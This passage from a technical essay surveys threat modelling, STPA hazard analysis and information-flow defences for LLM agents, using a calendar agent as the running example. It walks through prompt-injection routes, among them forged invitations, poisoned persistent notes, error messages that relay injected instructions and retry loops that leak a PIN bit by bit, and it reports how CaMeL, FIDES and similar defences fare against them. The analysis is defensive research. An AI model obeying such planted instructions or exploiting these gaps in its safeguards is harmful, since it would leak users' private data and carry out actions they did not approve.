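The differences in the share of requirements found were statistically significant. STPA took significantly longer than the other two methods, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it less efficient. But dividing the first column by the time gives about 23% of the requirements per hour with STPA, 21% with FMEA and 16% with fault trees. The students also had a two-hour limit, so those using STPA may have run out of time.

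The percentages don't show how many requirements the students missed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, but they calculated it from the requirements the groups reported, without an independent list of correct answers. The three averages add up to 100%, which suggests each is a share of everything reported and that a requirement found with two methods counted twice. A group that reported more requirements would then score higher, even if some were less important. The comparison also uses only nine group reports, three for each method.

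No group used a security method, so the experiment provides no evidence about STRIDE. Neither this experiment nor the studies of the ship and the smartphone key tested an agent built on a language model.

### A wargame with an AI agent

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University tested STPA-Sec on a system that includes an AI agent. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a military base. The agent turns one operator's intentions into missions for the drones, and a computer vision model looks for intruders. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences, while a red team used a modified version to plan attacks without full knowledge of the system.

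The modified version starts from the losses the attacker wants to cause. The red team then worked out what any system of this kind must do, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and reporting intruders, and looked for ways to make each function fail. Both teams identified the same four losses: deaths or injuries, damaged equipment, failure to defend the base, and leaked information. The blue team put deaths and injuries first, and the red team leaked information. The red team also found one hazard that the blue team missed, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

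The red team proposed 21 attacks. Of these, 20 were relevant to the system, the blue team had not anticipated 11, and 10 were at least partly successful. Three of the attacks aimed to keep the drones from raising an alert about an intruder:

| Attack | Blue team's defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders dress as friendly forces | Visual tags that identify friendly forces | The attack fails |
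| Intruders wear patterns that confuse the vision model | Training and image processing, which the team had considered | Needs practical testing |
| Attackers create ambiguous signals elsewhere, and the drone leaves its route to investigate | None | The attack succeeds |

In the third attack, the drone does what its designers intended. An outsider could use the calendar agent in a similar way by sending invitations that clash with the user's meetings, so that the agent moves those meetings. The invitations would need no hidden instructions.

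Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. The result supports this only in part, because the blue team anticipated fewer than half of them. Since both teams used forms of the same method, they may also have missed the same attacks. One case needed practical testing, which suggests that the teams settled at least some outcomes by argument, without attacking working drones. Neither team used STRIDE, so the exercise doesn't show whether STRIDE would have done better or worse. The exercise does suggest that any threat model would benefit from having a second team attack the design before the first team finalises its list of threats.

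### Using both on the calendar agent

The ship study's recommendation also works with STPA. The analyst first uses STPA to find a scenario that leads to harm, and then applies STRIDE only to the parts involved in it. In one scenario from the STPA analysis, the calendar service rejects a change, the agent believes it succeeded, and the participants arrive at the wrong time. The relevant parts are the calendar service, a process with six possible threats, and the flow that carries its replies, which has three. The analyst has nine questions to answer instead of 63:

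- Spoofing the calendar service could produce a false confirmation.
- Tampering with the reply could remove the rejection.
- Denial of service could stop the reply from arriving, and the agent might then assume that the change had worked.

The STPA scenario shows why these threats matter, and STRIDE suggests how someone could cause it deliberately. Starting with STRIDE is also useful. After finding that someone could forge an invitation from Bob's manager, the analyst can use STPA to trace which commands the forgery would influence and whether the agent receives any feedback that would expose it.

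Combining the methods doesn't fill a gap that both share. A combined analysis would still miss the approved tool that later changes its behaviour, unless the analyst added the tool's supplier to the diagram or control structure. OWASP's list would prompt the analyst to consider this case.

### How much work is involved

The calendar agent has four commands, including ending a run and saving a note. Raeisdanaei and colleagues estimate 16 loss scenarios per command, which gives 64 STPA scenarios, close to the 63 questions in the STRIDE analysis. Unrolling ten steps adds about 240 STRIDE questions but no STPA scenarios, because each scenario can cover any number of steps. The number of STPA scenarios grows with the number of commands, so an agent with 50 tools could have 800 even if its runs were short.

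These counts are a poor guide to how long the work takes. An analyst might dismiss a STRIDE question in seconds, whereas writing a loss scenario requires explaining how several causes combine. But many of the possible loss scenarios turn out not to exist. In their companion paper, Yu and colleagues applied the data-flow version to a car's diagnostic and software update system and found 17 insecure behaviours and 23 loss scenarios, or about 1.4 per behaviour. Raeisdanaei and colleagues estimated four per unsafe control action.

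### Letting a language model make the lists

Listing unsafe control actions and loss scenarios is repetitive, so it makes sense to use a language model to help. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, the system's losses and hazards, and some examples, then asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

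The second score is too generous because the reviewers accepted 22 scenarios that referred to hazards from unrelated systems, which the researchers had included in the input. One described a satellite failing to collect scientific data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The main example also came from the *STPA Handbook*, which the model may have seen during training. The test measured how many of the model's suggestions were acceptable but didn't count the real problems it missed.

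*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that guards against one kind of omission. A language model proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. For each command, ordinary code then creates four slots, one for each way the command could be unsafe, and the model has to fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The model can still leave out a command entirely. If it overlooked the calendar agent's ability to save notes, the code would create no slots for that command and the tool would report no gap.

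Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a landing system for drones. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers treat this as a difference in thoroughness, but part of it may come from how finely each model divided the system into controllers and commands. The wording of the description also affected the count. With two weaker models, descriptions of the same software in 66, 227 and 490 words produced 60, 48 and 80 unsafe control actions respectively, so a long list is not evidence of a complete analysis.

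Specific instructions improved the tool's behaviour. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard or claiming too much certainty. The tool's average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.03 without special instructions to 1.85 with 21 rules for safety analysis. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The researchers devised the scoring rules themselves, and no safety engineers independently assessed the tool's work, so the scores don't show how its analyses compare with an expert's.

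Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found included an unlogged model call, a report sent out with errors still in it, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. For example, someone could change the calendar agent's system description to say that only the user can write event descriptions. A model relying on that description would leave out the supplier review attack, and its analysis could still look complete. An engineer can check the claim by sending the calendar an invitation from an outside account and looking for its text in the output of `list_events`.

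## How can the findings become rules that hold at every step?

Threat modelling and hazard analysis produce lists of things that should not happen. A developer can turn an entry into a rule that ordinary code checks before each tool call. But an agent's loop has no fixed length, so the developer also needs a reason to believe the rule will still hold at the thousandth step.

### Two ways to check a loop

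The more direct way is to unroll the loop to a fixed number of steps and examine every sequence up to that length. Suppose the rule for the calendar agent is that no email may contain details of an event that the recipient does not attend. With three tools, there are 3 + 9 = 12 sequences of one or two calls, and one of them, `list_events` followed by `send_email`, can break the rule. There are 88,572 sequences of up to ten calls, which a computer can search. A search that finds a violation returns the exact sequence of calls, which an engineer can replay.

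Even if the search finds nothing, the eleventh call could still break the rule. A search that begins every run with an empty notes file will also miss Thursday's leak of the budget meeting, however many calls it allows, because that leak depends on a note from Monday.

The alternative is to find a property that every step preserves. Let s be the state of the whole system, including the context, the calendar and the notes file, and let P(s) mean that the property holds in that state. The analyst has to show two things:

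1. P(s₀) is true, where s₀ is the starting state.
2. Whenever P(s) is true and the program allows a step from s to s′, P(s′) is also true.

P then holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on without limit. For the calendar agent, P could be "all text that derives from an outsider's text carries the label *untrusted*". It holds at the start if the notes file is empty and the calendar service labels each invitation on arrival. The analyst then checks each way in which text can move:

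| Step | Why the property still holds |
|---|---|
| `list_events` returns a description | The program keeps the description's label when it adds the text to the context. |
| The model writes a tool call or a note | The program labels the output untrusted if anything in the context is untrusted. |
| `update_event` changes an event | The event takes the label of the new text. |
| The program saves a note | It saves the label with the text. |
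| A new run loads the notes file | The program restores the label. |

These five arguments cover any number of runs. If the developer had saved notes as plain text, the fourth argument would have failed, and the analyst would have found the weakness that searching single runs misses.

Choosing the property is the hard part. "The agent never emails a stranger because an outsider told it to" may be true of the real system and still fail the second condition, which covers every state where the property holds. In one such state, an unlabelled malicious note is already in the file, and the next step could break the rule. The analyst has to add the property about labels and prove the two together. The argument also fails if the table omits a route, such as an error message that quotes an event description.

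*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves such a property for a small programming language designed for agents. Every value in the language has a label, and every operation passes labels on. The computer-checked proof shows that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. It covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running.

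### How one label spreads

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how to attach labels to everything in an agent's loop. If L(x) is the label of x, the context's label changes at each step as follows:

L(cₜ₊₁) = L(cₜ) ⊔ L(oₜ₊₁)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as each. Trusted text combined with untrusted text counts as untrusted. For secrecy, a label can be the set of people who may read the data. Combining two labels then leaves only the people in both sets. If only the user may read about the medical appointment, and the user and Bob may read about their meeting, then only the user may read text that derives from both.

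Costa and colleagues use these labels in two policies. The agent may take a consequential action, such as changing an event, only if trusted data led to it. It may send data only to people allowed to read it. The program can refuse a call that breaks a policy, or ask the user to approve it.

In the calendar agent, a single untrusted description is enough to restrict almost everything:

- On Monday, `list_events` returns the supplier review's description, and the whole context becomes untrusted. The agent's change to the review and its new note both take that label.
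- On Tuesday, the user deletes the invitation, but the note keeps its label.
- On Thursday, the program loads the notes file, so the context is untrusted before the agent makes its first call. Any note that the agent adds will be untrusted too.

If the agent runs 20 times a week, and each run changes the calendar once and sends one email, the user would have to approve 40 actions a week. Compared with asking about every call, the labels would eliminate only the requests about `list_events`.

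Thursday's label is correct, because an attacker did write the rule in the note. But a harmless note that Bob prefers afternoons would get the same label if the agent wrote it after reading the invitation, because the label covers everything that could have influenced the text, whether or not it did. Costa and colleagues mention one way to reduce this effect, which is to work out which messages influenced a response and generate it again from those messages alone.

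They measured how much the policies reduced task completion on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. With no attacks, a basic agent using GPT-4o completed 75% of the office tasks without the policies and 37% with them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

One remedy is Willison's *dual-LLM pattern*, which uses two models with separate contexts. The first plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a second, *quarantined* model that can't call tools.

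The planner can also use data without seeing it. The program stores the supplier review's description in a variable and shows the planner only a name such as `#description_1`. The planner can put that name in a tool call, and the program replaces the name with the text when it runs the call. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, hides a value only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive.

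A developer therefore has to label the fields of an event separately. Kariyappa and colleagues propose that a tool's developer publish, for each free-text field, who controls it and what it may convey. Their system treats calendar descriptions this way. Fields with a fixed format, such as numbers, need only an automatic format check. That check would not catch a false time, since an outsider who sends an invitation chooses its time as well as its description.

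Hiding the text works if the agent can choose its calls without reading it. Moving a meeting to the first free hour requires only times, but deciding which of two meetings matters more may require reading their descriptions. The planner can then query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as whether a meeting can move. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker one bit of influence and a choice among eight answers gives three, both too few to spell out an email address. But the influence can add up over a long run. In FIDES, two yes-or-no answers together have the same label as one, so the label doesn't record how many choices the attacker has made.

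The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered part of the lost usefulness in every task area except travel, where the policies rarely interfered with tasks and the model made mistakes with the variables. The policies stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as genuine. The count excluded attacks that only changed the content of a text, for example by making a summary misleading.

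### Relabelling on purpose

A person or program can also change a label deliberately. *Endorsement* marks untrusted data as trusted, and *declassification* allows more people to read secret data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten; otherwise, the user has to approve each one.

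Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to labels because researchers count only the tasks that a labelled agent finishes without help, even though an unprotected agent in real use would need approval for each consequential action. By their count, basic labels reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Their agent Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

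The researchers assumed that a person would approve every request in a successful run, and they counted requests only in runs without an attack. The results therefore don't show whether people would endorse malicious text. Prudentia allows a call that sends data if the context is trusted, even when the recipients are not on the list of permitted readers. If the user skimmed the supplier review's description and endorsed it, the agent could email the week's appointments to the organiser without asking again.

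In tests by Garby and colleagues, endorsement helped an agent complete tasks but also exposed it to attack. The agent, Randori, attempted 16 AgentDojo banking tasks three times each. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 of the 48 attempts when it could endorse data and 30 when it could not. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs ended in a successful attack, and both depended on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* concludes that developers still need principled rules for when they can safely relax a label.

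### CaMeL and what later tests found

The best-known design that combines these ideas is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a Python program. An interpreter runs the program, sending untrusted text to a quarantined model when it needs to extract values such as dates. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policies before every tool call. Because the planning model writes the program before either model reads the supplier review's description, the description can't add a line that emails the user's appointments.

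*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests were less favourable. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4o, without the parts that need manual configuration. It completed 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 80.4% for an unprotected agent. The loss was concentrated in travel tasks, where completion fell from 70% to 25%. They attribute the decline to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't adapt to what the tools return. With CaMeL, average attack success across three benchmarks fell from 23.7% to 4.8%.

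One of the successful attacks used a feedback path that the design had overlooked. The agent had to book a restaurant based on its rating, and the program tried to convert a review's text into a number. The conversion failed, and the error message quoted the review, which contained an instruction to reserve a particular hotel. The planner read the message to correct its program and added the hotel reservation.

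Garby and colleagues found another gap in the same place. CaMeL's loop for retrying a failed program runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether a policy blocks it, so 14 retries would be enough to reveal a four-digit PIN. Randori avoids this leak by testing its program on invented data until it works, and only then running it on the real data.

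They also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models:

| Model | Completed without policy checks | Completed with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

With the checks on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but many runs did not finish. Randori completed 36 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2 with its own checks always on. There were only 16 different tasks, so the percentages for GPT-5.2 are uncertain by about 19 to 27 points either way.

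*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should help with failures caused by bad programs, but they will not help when the task itself needs a data flow that the policy prohibits. Two different models got identical scores in the banking tests, which suggests that prohibited data flows were the main limit there.

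CaMeL's protection also depends on how strict its policies are. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that plant false data instead of instructions, for example by imitating the marks that separate fields, so that the quarantined model extracts the wrong value. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 25.0% against CaMeL without policies, 23.1% with its normal policies, and never with a strict version that also tracked indirect influence. According to the paper, though, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

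In *The Framing Gap* (2026), by contrast, none of 210 attacks succeeded against a CaMeL-style design, which also completed nine of ten ordinary tasks. But each test had only one step and the agent's plan did not depend on the page's content, so the agent never had to revise its plan.

### From two requirements to two specifications

The STPA analysis produced two requirements for the calendar agent, which must keep private details out of emails (REQ1) and notify participants promptly (REQ2). Doshi and colleagues apply labels to these requirements and turn each into a specification that code can check.

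**SPEC1** limits the flow of information. An event's details are private to everyone who does not attend it, and anything derived from private data is at least as private. If R(d) is the set of people who may read data d, the agent may send d to a recipient r only if

r ∈ R(d)

**SPEC2** requires an order of calls. Directly after each `update_event`, the agent must send one email to every attendee of that event.

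A program can check SPEC1 by looking at one call and its labels. For SPEC2, it has to store information between calls, such as a set W of attendees who have not yet been told about the change. Each update fills W, and each email removes its recipient. Until W is empty, the program refuses every call except an email to someone in W and does not let the run end. This turns a rule about order into a property that each step can preserve. Refusing calls doesn't make the model write the missing emails, so ordinary code has to send them if the model stops or reaches its step limit.

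The supplier review attack shows why two correct specifications may not be enough. SPEC1 blocks Monday's email because the organiser does not attend the user's other appointments. On Thursday, the agent first adds the attacker to the budget meeting. The attacker is now an attendee, so SPEC1 permits the email and SPEC2 requires it. The developer needs a third rule that allows only trusted data to determine an event's list of attendees. Labels on individual arguments, as in FIDES, can express this rule.

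Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four tiers:

| Tier | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the call | An email contains data that is private to its recipient. |
| Mustlist | Requires the call | Each attendee gets an email after a change. |
| Allowlist | Permits the call without asking | This is the first email to an attendee about the change. |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | An email may need to include private information. |

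The paper proposes a component outside the agent that would intercept every tool call and apply these tiers, so the model can't ignore them. The component would use labels supplied by every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), stating what the tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A label could also be "unsure", which would lead to a confirmation request. The component was still a plan when the paper was published.

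### Can the specifications conflict?

Suppose the user has a meeting with Bob called "Cover during my treatment" and marks the title as private, even from Bob. When the meeting moves, SPEC2 requires an email to Bob and SPEC1 prohibits the title. An email that gives only the new time and place satisfies both. REQ1 permits a title in such emails but doesn't require one. Whether the agent can send that email depends on how the developer implements the rules:

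| Implementation | Can the agent satisfy both? |
|---|---|
| Each field of an event has its own label | Yes, by leaving out the title |
| One label covers the whole event | No, because the time is private too |
| One label covers the whole context | No, because the model has read the title |
| A template puts the title in every email | No |
| The program refuses `send_email` after `list_events` | No, whatever the email contains |

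The last row is a cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues offer as one way to keep private details out of emails. Combined with SPEC2, it prevents an agent that has read the calendar from moving any meeting with other attendees, because the agent could not send the notices afterwards.

If the program has to ask the user about a private title, it should ask before the agent changes the event, so that everyone keeps the old time until the user answers. The developer should also check the calendar, because SPEC1 covers only `send_email` and would not detect that Bob can read the title in the shared calendar entry.

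### What a bounded check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested their approach in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Its analyser searches all possible cases up to a chosen size. Their model contains steps, tools and labelled messages, and defines what counts as a leak of private data. Without policies, the analyser quickly found a sequence that leaked private data in an email. With the policies and confirmation steps, it found none.

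It also found safe sequences that remained possible, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants. This second search matters because rules that block every action would also prevent leaks. It would show, for example, that refusing every email after `list_events` is too strict.

The proof covers every sequence in the model up to a length limit that the paper does not state. A longer sequence could still break a rule unless the analyst finds a property that every step preserves. The real program may also contain a path that the model omits, as happened with CaMeL's error messages and retries.

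Both kinds of proof assume the labels are correct. If the calendar service marks every description as trusted because it is in the user's own calendar, the check will pass and the supplier review attack will still work. Costa and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by marking as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a developer doesn't know in advance which fields future attacks will use.

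Tool descriptions need the same scrutiny, because the model reads them when it plans. FIDES's guarantees depend on these descriptions being trustworthy, but MCP's guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues suggest limiting agents to trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels.

An action can reveal information even when no private text leaves the system. When the agent moves the noon meeting, Bob learns that something else probably came up at noon. Costa and colleagues guarantee only *explicit secrecy*, which covers the direct flow of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. A guarantee that covered such inferences would prevent the agent from doing its job, which is to move a shared meeting because of a private appointment.

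### A procedure for a working team

The following procedure is a synthesis. Each step draws on methods from the named sources, none of which tested the whole combination.

1. List the state and the feedback paths. Start with the control structure from Leveson and Thomas's STPA, then add everything that one run can change and another can read. The calendar agent's list includes the notes file, the events, Bob's agent and the error messages that return to the model.
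2. Write down losses and adversaries. Leveson and Thomas supply the method for losses, and the STRIDE questions of Kohnfelder and Garg help to identify what an attacker could do. Include the agent itself as a source of harm, as Narasimha's threat model does.
3. Examine sequences. Follow untrusted text from its entry point to each harmful action, as Schneider does with his zones, and continue into at least one later run. Then use STPA's four questions to find commands that are missing, mistimed or incomplete.
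4. Set bounds on whatever repeats. Hou and colleagues' idea of bound coverage helps to check that a limit applies to the right path, such as how often one meeting may move in a day. Limits on suspicious actions should survive the end of a run, as they do in Wu and colleagues' LoopHarness. Decide what the program must finish before a limit takes effect.
5. Enforce the rules outside the model. Sort them into Doshi and colleagues' four tiers, and use the labels and variables of Costa and colleagues where a rule depends on the source of data. Search short sequences for violations, look for a property that every step preserves, and confirm that the agent can still do its job.
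6. Test over many runs. Plant text in one run and observe several later ones, as Xu and colleagues did, and repeat each attack, as CAISI did. A perfect score can still leave considerable doubt. With two models, Randori resisted all 141 of the more demanding attack runs, but these were 47 cases repeated three times, and Garby and colleagues calculate that the true rate of resistance could be as low as 92.4%.
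7. Repeat the analysis when the model or the tools change. Hong and colleagues treat a model upgrade as a control action with its own hazards, and Schneider's stored hashes can reveal a changed tool description. If the developer gives the calendar agent a fourth tool, for reading shared documents, the property about labels needs one more argument, for the text that the tool returns. A search of every ten-call sequence has to start again, with 1,048,576 sequences instead of 59,049.
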